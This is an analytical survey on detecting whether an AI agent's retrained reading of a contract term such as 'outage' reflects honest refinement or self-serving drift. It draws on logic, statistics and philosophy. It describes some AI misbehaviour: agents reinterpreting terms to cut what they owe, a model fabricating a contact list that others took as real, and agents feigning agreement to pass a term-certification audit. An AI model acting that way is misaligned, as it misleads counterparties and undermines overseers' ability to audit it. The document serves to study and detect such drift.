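# Telling honest conceptual refinement from opportunistic drift in agreed terms

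## How an agreed term can change its meaning after an update

Contracts and standing agreements use terms such as "outage", "defect" or "high risk", and somebody has to decide which events they cover. When an AI system makes that decision, an update to the system can change which events count, and therefore what the parties owe each other, even though the text of the agreement stays the same. Sometimes the updated system models its subject better, but sometimes the new reading has more to do with what it saves the party that adopted it. Few researchers have studied how to tell these two cases apart in AI agents, so much of the useful evidence comes from bank risk models, accounting, law, psychology and economic theory.

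Suppose agent A runs a cloud service for agent B and owes B a credit of 100 for each "outage". The two share a log of 1,000 recorded incidents. Before retraining, A classifies 40 of them as outages and owes 4,000. After retraining, A separates "outage" from a new category, "degraded service", and reclassifies the same log. It removes 15 of the original 40 outages and adds 3 incidents it had not counted before, for a total of 28. A now owes 2,800 under the same contract, which leaves B 1,200 worse off.

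In this example, "outage" is the agreed term, the word whose application decides what someone owes. A is the reviser, whose concept of an outage changed after the agreement. B is the counterparty, to whom A owes the credits.

A has a respectable case for the new concept. Slow responses and complete failures to respond often have different causes and need different repairs, and customers can sometimes work around slow responses. An engineer who distinguishes the two may well predict repair times better than one who doesn't. The 3 new entries also support A's case, since each costs A 100.

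B can accept all this and still be uneasy, because A both applies the term and pays under it, and A or its operator chose the retraining data and objective. An engineer could defend many ways of dividing up 1,000 incidents, and the one A arrived at cuts its bill by 30 per cent. B cannot see the other divisions or tell whether A had reason to look for them.

### The word and the cases it covers

An agent's world model is whatever in the agent generates its predictions, such as A's predictions of how long an incident will last or which customers it will reach. An ontology is the set of categories the model uses to describe things, such as servers, requests and outages. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the two terms almost interchangeably, and says an "ontological crisis" occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and a goal stated in the old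 one loses its clear meaning. Retraining adjusts the model's internal parameters to fit new data or a new objective. Which events the model counts as outages depends on those parameters, so retraining can change the meaning of "outage" even if nobody edits its definition.

It helps to distinguish a word from its application, the set of cases to which a party applies it. Adrian and Plaza's *Agent-based agreement over concept meaning using contrast sets* represents a concept as a sign, a definition and the objects that the sign covers. In its furniture shop example, a buyer asks for one armchair and four chairs. An armchair is ordinarily a kind of chair, but by naming it separately the buyer has narrowed "chair" to chairs without arms. A seller who delivered three armchairs and two plain chairs would follow the dictionary but get the order wrong. Naming "degraded service" separately narrows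 "outage" in the same way. However, Adrian and Plaza's agents notice a disagreement, exchange reasons and adapt to each other with no money at stake, whereas A redrew its categories alone when it had a bill to pay.

A new category tends to disturb old classifications even when nobody has an interest in the result. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a study of image classifiers, examines "negative flips", cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and notes that they are most likely when an update adds classes. So B should expect some cases to move out of "outage" once "degraded service" exists. But splitting off part of a category cannot add cases to it, so some other part of the boundary must also have changed to explain the 3 cases that moved into "outage".

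Updates that add no new categories can also change how a model handles individual cases, even as the model improves on average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of small open-weight language models. Across five updates within a model family, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Yet on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems that its predecessor had solved, depending on the pair. The old model's low confidence was a fair guide to which multiple-choice answers would flip, but on MBPP it ranged from mildly useful to no better than chance. If a clear-cut case stops counting as an "outage" after an update, B therefore has some evidence of manipulation but not proof, because ordinary updates change confident answers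 too. The comparison is limited because programming problems come with tests that settle who is right, while "outage" has only what the parties agreed.

A sensible first step is to investigate changed classifications. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes measuring the probability that two consecutive versions give different outcomes on the same request. For A, this is 18 in 1,000, or 1.8 per cent, which is more than the net fall of 12 outages would suggest. A value above zero is not necessarily a failure, because some changes are improvements.

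### Divergence without a bad actor

Two agents can come to use a word differently without either of them gaining by it. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, point out that fine-tuning, different standing instructions or independent updates can each shift a term, even between agents built on the same base model. They imagine one agent that tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the first means any case that raises a concern and the second means only severe ones, the system fails silently while both appear to enforce one policy. (Their remedy is to certify terms by testing both agents on shared events.)

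Sometimes a term's meaning changes because of poor version control. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports on a multi-agent analytics platform where nothing kept the agents on the same version of their domain definitions, so one could use version 1 of a station hierarchy while another used version 2. Vague wording adds to the problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how a model may interpret the same ambiguous expression differently for different users, and how a vague shared word can let groups cooperate without settling their differences. A and B may have been able to sign because "outage" left the slow-service cases open. If so, a retrained model that settles those cases has changed the agreement, even if its answer is sensible.

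Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "shared-understanding drift" for a change that affects a whole group. Agents in a common environment adapt to one another, and their vocabulary and conventions gradually drift away from the facts, or from what the people who set the task meant, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. Their example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look it up, it created an empty file named after the list, which other agents then took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

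Nobody profited from the contact list, which shows that a false shared belief can grow and resist correction without anyone having an interest in it. But it is one episode, and it began with a fabrication rather than a retraining, so it doesn't show how often contract terms drift in this way. It also bears on a defence that A might offer, that B's own agent accepts the new reading. If the two agents have adapted to each other for long enough, their agreement is weak evidence of what the original parties meant. Reid and colleagues distinguish this shared drift from "semantic divergence", in which agents of different organisations read the same field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", in different ways. The outage case looks more like semantic divergence, except that one side's reading has also changed, with financial consequences.

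### Four possible causes

At least four things could have produced A's 28.

A change to a term is *honest refinement* if evidence about the world explains it and A would have made it regardless of who gained. Data from more incidents showed that slow services behave differently from dead ones, and A's model was updated to draw the line between them to fit that data.

*Random drift* is change with no systematic cause. A different random seed, or a different order of training examples, would have put the term's border elsewhere. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied a related process in which language-model agents repeatedly name the same object and pick up labels from each other. No label is better than another and there is no reward, but the agents still converge. In the mathematical model, each agent holds a probability for every label. A speaker sends one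 label drawn from its probabilities, and the listener shifts a step towards it. These random draws are enough to tip agents that began perfectly undecided, who would stay undecided if speakers sent their whole set of probabilities instead. With 8 GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800, a weak bias made "Cat" win consistently.

Tanaka identifies real bias by comparing results with what pure luck would produce. The same approach probably applies to A, although the experiment studies how a population settles on a word rather than how one agent retrains. If A's change were random, repeating the retraining should remove different incidents, and over many repeats it should raise the bill about as often as it lowers it. A shift that recurs every time has a systematic cause, though that cause may not be money.

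*Sincere drift shaped by payoffs in training* can occur if A's operator trains several versions and keeps the one that earns most per customer. Versions with a narrow concept of "outage" pay out less, so they tend to be kept. The chosen model then classifies each incident as it was trained to, without comparing B's credits with its own interest. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of pressure among agents that interact repeatedly, where outcomes favour strategies that extract more value, whether or not the people in charge approve of them. Research on reward-shaped reasoning in language models is also relevant to this mechanism.

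In *deliberate reinterpretation*, the familiar case, A or someone at its operator realizes that a narrower reading of the term would reduce what A owes, and adopts it for that reason.

Payoff-shaped drift and deliberate reinterpretation are both forms of opportunistic drift, in which a concept changes because the change benefits the reviser. The reviser may be more to blame in one case than the other, but B loses 1,200 in both.

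### From intent to the reversed-payoff question

B will naturally ask whether A changed the term's meaning on purpose. For a trained system, that question is hard even to state, because a network that has learned from data has no explicit part for intentions. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton found formal accounts of intent that suit AI "surprisingly rare" outside one tradition of agent design, which builds in beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit parts.

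*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed attempt to do without such parts. Its basic definition is that an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he could have the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn the garage if the car were certain to burn anyway. This definition can be tested without access to the agent's inner states, by fixing the outcome and checking whether the behaviour changes. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls this "behavioral rather than mentalistic".

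Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, with mixed results. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to get emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer was intended to get the user help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused once the prompt added that the user already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues consider the explanation that the extra sentence, meant to hold one outcome fixed, also alerted the model to what the text was. This is more likely than the literal reading of the test, that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user bomb-making.

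Suppose that B fixes the bill at 2,800 however A classifies the log, and watches whether A goes back to reporting 40 outages. A might do so if it had deliberately reinterpreted the term. But if A's concept of an outage shifted during training, A would go on reporting 28, because the payoff influenced the concept during training and has no effect when the finished model reads a log. B would correctly conclude from the test that A did not reinterpret the term on purpose, but the result would not help B find out why its credits fell.

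So it seems better to ask whether A would have made the same change if it had cost A what it now gains. This reversed-payoff question doesn't require deciding what A wanted, or whether A can want anything. It involves imagining the whole retraining, including the choice of data and the choice among candidate versions, under a contract that pays A 100 for each outage, so that losing 12 of them costs A 1,200. An honest refinement would still happen under that contract, but payoff-shaped drift and deliberate reinterpretation would not.

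Random drift also passes this test, because a chance change would have happened regardless of its benefit. The test therefore separates changes that depend on benefit from those that do not, but it does not show whether the new concept is any good.

The question of whether A would have made the same revision with the payoff reversed doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. The data might support some split between slow and dead service, while the payoff determined exactly where the line fell. Then perhaps 9 of the 15 departures would have happened anyway, and B's complaint is about the other 6. A more awkward possibility is that A found a real distinction, but studied outages closely only because they were expensive, and would never have looked with the payoff reversed. The answer then counts against A although everything A found is true. Counting it against A seems roughly right to me, even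 if blaming A does not, because an agent that investigates only where it stands to save money will produce a run of sound revisions that all favor it.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

B cannot directly observe how A's concept would have changed if the payoffs had been reversed, because A retrained only once, under one contract. Somebody could in principle retrain a copy of A with the payoffs reversed, but they would need A's data, A's co-operation and a lot of money. B can instead look for indirect evidence in the merit of the new concept, the direction and timing of the change, its consistency across contexts and the origin of the retraining data.

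The likelihood ratio measures how much such a test tells B. It is the probability of the evidence under one cause divided by its probability under another:

LR = Pr(evidence | opportunistic drift) / Pr(evidence | honest refinement)

Suppose B's only evidence is that A's bill fell after A revised the term. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of opportunistic revisions lower the reviser's bill, compared with 50 per cent of honest ones. A lower bill is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the revision was opportunistic. If B initially put the probability of opportunism at 20 per cent, the odds were 1 to 4. The evidence raises them to 1.8 to 4, a probability of about 31 per cent. B has reason to be more suspicious than before, but would probably still be wrong to accuse A.

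A second piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 would raise B's estimate to about 57 per cent, but only if the two pieces are independent given the cause. The result also depends heavily on the figure for honest revisions. Fifty per cent would be reasonable if honest changes were as likely to widen a term as to narrow it, but carving a new category out of an old one usually narrows the old one, as "armchair" narrows "chair". If 80 per cent of honest revisions of that type lower the bill, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and B learns almost nothing from the smaller bill.

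## Measuring which cases and duties have moved

B cannot judge why A's concept of an outage changed until it knows what changed, and it cannot tell that from the bill alone. The same bill could result from 12 changed verdicts, from the 18 that A actually changed, or from 68 if A had replaced all 40 outages with 28 different ones. B can find out which only by comparing the old and new versions' verdicts on the same incidents. Incidents that have a public identifier and a verdict from each version can serve as *test cases*.

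### Certifying a term

Schoenegger and colleagues designed a certification protocol that provides most of the records B needs. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, they treat a term's meaning as the situations in which a speaker would assent to it or dissent from it, so nobody has to examine either agent's internal workings.

The parties start with events that both can inspect, such as the incidents in the log. For each event, each party gives a verdict of assent if it judges that the term applies, dissent if it judges that the term doesn't, or neutral. They record the verdicts in a public ledger that they can add to but not alter, so an outsider can redo the calculation. An event is an eligible comparison if neither verdict is neutral, and a contradiction if one party assented and the other dissented.

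Suppose there are k eligible comparisons and c contradictions. The observed rate, p = c/k, comes from a sample, and the true rate could be higher. The protocol therefore uses the Wilson upper bound, a ceiling that the true rate should exceed only with a small, chosen probability:

u = [p + z²/2k + z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here z depends on the confidence required, and is 1.645 for 95 per cent. A term is certified if u is no higher than a threshold the parties have chosen and the term passes a coverage test, which requires that both agents gave definite verdicts on a large enough share of the events where at least one did. Agents then use only certified terms for decisions they have to agree on.

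If the agents never contradict each other, the formula simplifies to u = z²/(k + z²). With z² at about 2.71, u falls to 5 per cent when k is 19 × 2.71, or about 51.4. The parties therefore need 52 comparisons without a contradiction to certify a term at a 5 per cent threshold. One contradiction raises the requirement to 87, and two raise it to 118.

The guarantee is approximate. If two agents truly disagree on 5 per cent of events, 52 random comparisons will still show no contradiction 6.9 per cent of the time, slightly above the stated 5 per cent. Liu and Kott (2009), in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, found that the Wilson bound mostly errs towards caution when the true rate is small, but can be less reliable at particular rates. The exact Clopper-Pearson bound never falls below its stated confidence, but would require 59 comparisons. The seven extra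 comparisons seem worthwhile when money depends on the result.

B should worry more about the percentage's denominator. Suppose B treats the old and new versions of A as the two agents and audits the whole log. There are 18 contradictions in 1,000 comparisons, the upper bound is 2.6 per cent, and the term "outage" passes the test easily, even though B has lost 30 per cent of its credits. A could have struck out 38 of the 40 outages and still passed. If B instead audited a random sample of 52 incidents, the sample would have a 38 per cent chance of containing none of the 18 that changed.

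This happens because outages are rare, and hundreds of incidents are clearly not outages under either version. B would do better to take its test cases from the 43 incidents that count as outages under at least one version. Of these, 18 (42 per cent) count as outages under only one.

### When a certified term drifts

Because agents change, Schoenegger and colleagues repeat the audit at intervals on a fresh sample of recent events and withdraw any term that no longer passes. This recertification shows that two agents now use a term differently, but not which of them changed. To find that out, B has to go back to the old event identifiers and have A classify the same incidents again.

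Agents can restore a withdrawn term by renegotiating it. They adopt the reading of the more entrenched agent, the one with more definite verdicts on record, and then repeat the audit. Schoenegger and colleagues describe this as a sketch, and it would probably work badly between A and B. A classifies every incident, while B may check only the ones it might dispute. A would then have the longer record, so its new reading would become the standard. One remedy would be to count the verdicts behind each reading instead of each agent. A's verdicts from before the update would then support the old meaning.

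The evidence that the protocol works comes mostly from simulations. Two simulated agents shared six colour terms and 1,000 events, 400 for the audit and 600 to measure the results. Random noise made 5 per cent of verdicts neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the others. The threshold was 5 per cent and the confidence level was 95 per cent.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement using all terms | Disagreement using certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
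|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from noise | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| One agent differs on some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| Random readings | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

With random readings, the protocol correctly certified nothing in 95 of 100 runs. The agents in the first row had identical concepts, yet on average 2.2 of their six terms failed, probably because noise and small samples kept the upper bound too high. Failure to certify a term is therefore weak evidence that its meaning has changed.

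In a separate simulation of 50 rounds, one term drifted at round 10. Without new audits, disagreement on the certified terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Recertification removed the drifted term and brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent, but the certified vocabulary shrank from an average of 4.4 terms to 3.5. Renegotiation raised it to 4.0.

Schoenegger and colleagues also tried the protocol on real language models. They fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 150 content-moderation examples each, using different mixes of labels so that the copies would diverge. At a threshold of 6 per cent, two of six terms passed: "benign", with no contradictions, and "sensitive", with 2 per cent. On 50 new events, disagreement was 5.3 per cent with all six terms and 2.6 per cent with the two that passed. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so the lower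 figure probably reflects one or two disagreements. Keeping only the terms that passed also removed "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderation contract would be hard to write without.

A reviser could exploit gaps in the protocol. If A changed its verdicts on 15 outages from assent to neutral rather than to dissent, none would count as a contradiction, coverage would barely change, and A would pay nothing for them. B should therefore also count moves from assent to neutral. Certifying words one at a time can also miss differences in how they combine. Schoenegger and colleagues note that two agents could agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk".

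They also assume that agents answer the audit honestly. An agent could feign agreement to get a term certified and later act on a different reading. They argue that to do this it would have to recognise the audit, foresee how its answers affect its later options, keep up the pretence across the test events and then switch back. In February 2026 they thought this "likely beyond current architectures", a judgement that may already be out of date. For more capable agents, they suggest random audit times and unseen test events.

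### Giving the count a sign

A count of contradictions doesn't show who gained. The count would still be 18 if A had dropped 3 outages and added 15, but A would then owe 1,200 more instead of 1,200 less.

Negative flips already have a direction, from right to wrong. Sheng and Lu calculate their rate by dividing the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right. A similar rate for A is the share of outages recognised by the old version that the new version drops, which is 15 of 40, or 37.5 per cent.

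This rate still treats every outage as equally valuable. To measure duties, let v(e) be 1 if a version counts incident e as an outage and 0 if it doesn't, and let w(e) be the credit that A owes for e if it is one. Then, adding over all the test cases:

net change = Σ w(e) × [v_new(e) − v_old(e)]

gross change = Σ w(e) × |v_new(e) − v_old(e)|

With every credit at 100, A's net change is −1,200 and its gross change is 1,800. Dividing the net by the gross gives −0.67, on a scale from −1 (every change lowered A's bill) to +1 (every change raised it). A *favourable revision* is one that lowers what the reviser owes or raises what others owe it.

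The weights can reverse the result. Suppose the 15 dropped incidents were brief and worth 20 each, and the 3 new ones were long and worth 400 each. The count would still be 15 to 3 in A's favour, but A would owe 900 more than before. Some duties don't add up incident by incident. If the contract lets B leave after five outages in a month, reclassifying one incident could take away a right worth more than all the credits. It is safer to work out everything A owes under each version and compare the totals.

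B also needs to know how many verdicts would have changed with no update. Language models can give different answers to the same question because they usually pick each word partly at random. Sheng and Lu avoid this by always taking the most probable next word, and they exclude answers cut off by the length limit, which would otherwise look like errors. B could ask A to run the old version over the log twice and use the number of verdicts that differ as a baseline.

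Ordinary updates can produce high counts too. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports negative flip rates of more than 60 per cent in some language-model updates, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one.

### Additions that leave old conclusions alone

Test cases reveal changes only in the cases tested. If A's categories take the form of written rules, logic can in principle check every possible case at once. *Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) studies this problem for engineers who add to a well-tested ontology and want to know whether the old part still behaves as it did.

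Their test is whether the enlarged ontology is a *conservative extension* of the old one, meaning that no statement of the form "all Cs are Ds" in the old vocabulary follows from it unless that statement already followed from the old ontology. Equivalently, if something could have fitted a description in the old vocabulary before the addition, something can still fit it afterwards.

Suppose the old rules say that every outage is an incident and earns a credit, that every incident has a symptom, and that a slow response is a kind of symptom. A now defines a degraded service as an incident with a slow response among its symptoms. This addition is conservative, meaning that it rules out nothing the old rules allowed. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2016), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, explain why this is true of any definition of a brand-new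 term. Any situation that fits the old rules still fits them when the new term is applied to exactly the things that meet its definition.

Then A adds that no degraded service is an outage. This implies that no incident with a slow response is an outage. That statement uses only old words, and the old rules did not imply it, so the extension is no longer conservative. The algorithm that Ghilardi and colleagues developed would return a *witness*, a description that something could fit before the change but nothing can fit after it. Here, a witness is "an outage with a slow response among its symptoms". B learns which kind of incident it will lose credits for, even if the log contains no example yet.

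A argued on engineering grounds that slow services and dead ones need different repairs. The definition alone lets A separate the two. A could have treated slow outages as a subcategory, predicted their repair times separately and kept paying for them. Only the rule that excludes them from "outage" changes what A pays, so B needs to ask about the motive for that rule and can ignore the definition.

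The same reasoning applies to any *conservative change*, one that adds distinctions without changing any conclusion stated in the old vocabulary. Such a change cannot move a duty that the old rules settle in the old vocabulary, so B need not ask why A made it. A new duty stated in new words, such as a smaller credit for "degraded service", would still need B's agreement. Only non-conservative changes need a test of motive, and many of them will be innocent. Ghilardi and colleagues, who note that engineers sometimes intend such changes, let the developer decide whether the new ontology describes the subject faithfully. But A, unlike their developer, has a counterparty and would be deciding what it owes B.

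The guarantee does not cover questions that the old rules leave open. In my example, one such question is whether an incident with a slow response is an outage. A could add only the harmless definition, pass the logical check, and then begin to answer "no" case by case, and B would need test cases to notice.

Two versions of a contract's terms should also be compared by the answers they give on data, because a bill is an answer to a query about data. Botoeva and colleagues distinguish ontologies used to reason about concepts from those used to query data. Two versions of an ontology used for queries are interchangeable only if they give the same answers on every relevant data set. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter show how much the type of query can matter. Between two versions of the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, they found 289 terms whose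 presence in the data changed the answers to simple queries about particular items. The number rose to 1,747 when queries could also link several items in more complex ways.

The result also depends on what the logical language can express. Suppose, adapting an example from Botoeva and colleagues, that under the old rule every outage affects some server, and under the new rule every outage affects both a primary server and a non-primary one. An outage must now affect at least two servers, so B gets nothing when a single server fails. But a language that cannot count cannot express "at least two". If "primary" is a new word, a check in that language will find no change in the old vocabulary.

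### What the check costs

For the logic that Ghilardi and colleagues use, the worst-case running time is doubly exponential, growing roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ as the ontology grows. The time is only singly exponential in the size of the old ontology, so a small addition to a large rulebook takes less time to check than a large addition. A witness can be too long to read, because its length can be triply exponential in the size of the addition. Protecting only part of the vocabulary, such as the words that decide payment, makes the worst case harder.

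The problem is manageable with simpler rules. The CEX2.5 program, which handles a language without "not" or "or", finds the affected terms in polynomial time. Konev and colleagues used it to compare successive versions of SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 300,000 terms, in about 11 minutes on an ordinary computer. Across their experiments, it produced 687,813 examples of changed conclusions. These averaged about six names, so most were short enough for a person to read.

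That language cannot state A's rule that no degraded service is an outage, but it can still reveal a narrower definition. If the old rules defined an outage as any incident longer than five minutes, and the new rules also require a complete failure to respond, then "every incident longer than five minutes is an outage" no longer follows. Since A has replaced a rule instead of adding one, B should run the comparison in both directions to find the conclusions A gained as well as those it lost.

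For richer languages there may be no complete check. In OWL 2 DL, a standard language for web ontologies, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an extension is conservative. When Prudhomme, De Colle and colleagues connected two widely used ontologies in *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024), they therefore used a weaker test and checked whether the connection changed which categories fell under which others.

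None of these methods applies directly to a neural network. A network has no list of rules from which conclusions follow, and its concept of an outage shows only in how it classifies inputs. B has to go back to test cases, which give a statistical bound instead of a proof. 52 comparisons with no contradictions bring the Wilson bound down to 5 per cent, but a bound of 1 per cent requires 268 and 0.1 per cent requires 2,703. The parties could limit the network to reporting facts such as response times, and use written rules to decide which incidents are outages. A logical check would then cover the rules, but retraining could still change how the network reports the facts.

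### Translating a duty into a new model

Retraining may also leave A with a model that has no category for "outage". The contract still requires credits for outages, so somebody has to translate the term into the new model's categories. De Blanc proposed a method for translating an agent's goals between models, and the same mathematics works for duties.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the agent between states with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain observations. A map, φ, assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. If the old goal gave every old state a value, the value of a new state is the average of those old values, weighted by the probabilities in φ. A second map goes from the old model to the new.

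de Blanc chooses the two maps together so that each model can simulate the other. Suppose the agent starts with a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts there what an action will do and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and for the observations. He measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total. The names of the states make no difference.

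In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map he found matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell almost evenly, with probability 0.503 for the old second cell and 0.496 for the old third. The right-hand end keeps its full value, so the agent still knows where to go.

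A duty attached to the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. Suppose A owed B 100 whenever A stood in the old third cell. Under the map, A owes 100 in the new fourth cell and 49.60 in the new middle cell. If the contract allows only full credits, somebody has to decide whether the middle cell counts. The corridor is symmetrical, so the small gap between 0.503 and 0.496 probably comes from the search and gives no reason to prefer either answer.

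The ends of the corridor translate cleanly because the agent can tell when it has reached them, while the cells between look alike to it. "Outage" may behave similarly. Both models can identify a service that has stopped responding, but slow service is more open to interpretation. B could test for this by translating each old state into the new model and back. In the corridor, each end returns to itself with near certainty, and each of the two cells between them does so with a probability of about 85 per cent.

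de Blanc's search started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several local optima, which are maps that no small adjustment improves, and he reports the best of ten runs. A reviser could run the same search ten times and keep the map that gave it the smallest bill, with a genuine calculation to support its choice. The contract could require the map with the smallest mismatch, but B would have to repeat the search to check it, and de Blanc warns that his method is ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. He does not describe the other optima, so it is unclear how much they would have changed what an agent wants or owes. Even an honest reviser, though, may have to choose between translations.

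## Whether the new concept is better

A new concept of an outage can be better for A's engineers without being better for deciding what A owes B. A's first defence is likely to be that its new concept is an improvement, but that alone doesn't show that B is only complaining about progress.

### What counts as an improvement

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of replacing a vague concept with a better one, which he called "explication". Brun (2015) describes two steps in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*. The first is to clarify the old concept informally, for example by listing cases where it clearly applies and cases where it clearly doesn't. The second is to write explicit rules for a new concept to replace it in some theory. Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word, which once covered whales, is good enough for a fishmonger. Biologists replaced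 it with a concept that means, roughly, a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, which excludes whales.

Carnap judged a replacement concept by four criteria, all matters of degree. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in the contexts that matter, and it should be more exact. It should also be fruitful, meaning that people can use it to state many general laws. If two candidates do equally well on these three criteria, the simpler one is better.

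A can make a case on each point. Of the 40 old outages, 25 still count as outages. A rule such as "at least 90 per cent of requests fail" is simple and more exact than the word "outage" alone. The new categories may also support useful generalisations, such as "slow services take longer to repair than dead ones".

However, Brun argues that similarity depends on whether the new concept can replace the old one for the purpose at hand, and that no fixed amount of overlap in cases is required. Botanists classify bananas and aubergines as berries but exclude strawberries, and that classification doesn't help a cook. In A's contract, "outage" is used to settle compensation, while A's engineers use the word to plan repairs. The new concept could work well for planning repairs but badly for settling compensation.

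Brun also finds no exact rules for weighing the criteria against each other, so A could stress exactness or similarity, whichever lowers its bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, goes further and says that no replacement is the "correct" one. It credits Howard Stein with the point that people have to compare two candidates in a language that belongs to neither. B can therefore insist on measures that mean the same under both concepts, such as minutes of repair time and numbers of lost customers. If A instead measures success by how well it predicts "outages" in the new sense, the new concept has an unfair advantage.

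### Redefinitions that protect a claim or an interest

Some redefinitions mainly protect a claim that ran into trouble under the old concept. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, called one version of this "monster-barring". His example is Euler's claim that, for any polyhedron, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A defender of the claim can reply, as Campbell puts it in *Grappling with Monsters*, that a real polyhedron has no holes. This reply saves the claim by changing what it is about.

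A could do the same. Suppose A advertises that it ends every outage within an hour, and then a service runs slowly for six hours. A could keep its advertisement true by replying that slow service was never an outage, but nobody would learn anything about its servers from that reply.

*Science as Successful Prediction* sets out a standard that Lakatos later proposed for changes to scientific theories. A new theory must predict facts that its predecessor did not, and some of those predictions must come true. A's split would meet this standard if, for example, it led A to predict that slow incidents cluster after database backups, and they did. The split would look like monster-barring if all the 15 dropped incidents had in common was that each had cost A 100.

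Still, a distinction that someone draws to save a claim can turn out to be sound. In Lakatos's dialogue, the students start calling some polyhedra "Eulerian" only after the counterexamples appear. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the term did mark off an important group, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. So even if B could prove that A split "outage" to save money, the split might be good engineering.

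Charles Stevenson's 1938 account of "persuasive definition" deals more directly with interests. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, quotes Stevenson's description of it as giving a familiar word a new conceptual meaning without much changing its emotive meaning. In Stevenson's example, one speaker says that a friend with little education lacks culture. The other replies that the friend has imagination and originality, and is therefore deeply cultured. "Cultured" is still praise, but different qualities now earn it. The credit in A's contract corresponds to the praise, since A still owes 100 per outage but different incidents now trigger the payment.

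Stevenson added that people may use such definitions "consciously or unconsciously", so his account fits drift produced by training as well as deliberate reinterpretation. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry by the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, locates the fault in building a definition with a particular case already in mind. It also points out that Stevenson calls only the second speaker's definition persuasive, although the first speaker relies on a definition too, the traditional one, which happens to exclude the friend. B is in a similar position to the first speaker, because B gets paid under the old reading of "outage". B is no more neutral than A, but the old reading has the stronger claim because the parties signed the contract under it.

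### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson argued against Carnap that replacing a concept only changes the subject, without solving the problem stated in terms of the old concept. Carnap replied that the vagueness of ordinary language often creates the problem, so a clearer problem may properly replace it.

Brun thinks people can usually meet Strawson's objection by specifying how far the new concept may depart from the old. He accepts that the objection has force when the old concept is the subject of the inquiry. A contract dispute seems to be such a case, because the parties are asking what A promised when it used the word "outage". Scientists can abandon a badly framed question, but A still owes whatever it promised, even if it would now phrase the promise differently.

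Keith Burgess-Jackson proposed a test, which Aberdein examines, for separating legitimate redefinitions from illegitimate ones. A word clearly applies to some cases, clearly doesn't apply to others, and is uncertain in borderline cases. A redefinition is illegitimate if it excludes a case where the word clearly applied or includes one where it clearly didn't. A redefinition that settles borderline cases is legitimate if an independent theory supports it. On this test, A could not stop counting an obvious outage as an outage but could settle doubtful cases on engineering grounds.

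Aberdein objects that the new theory can itself create the doubt. Once A has a theory on which slow services are not outages, slow services start to look like borderline cases, and A can settle them in its own favour. B could respond by accepting only doubts that existed before the update, and the recorded test cases might show which ones did. Aberdein considers a similar repair but finds it too strict, because it would rule out Gandhi's definition of a victory as one that leaves the defeated without hatred for the victor. That definition seems a fair use of the word. The strictness seems less harmful in a contract, where people have planned around the old usage and money depends on it.

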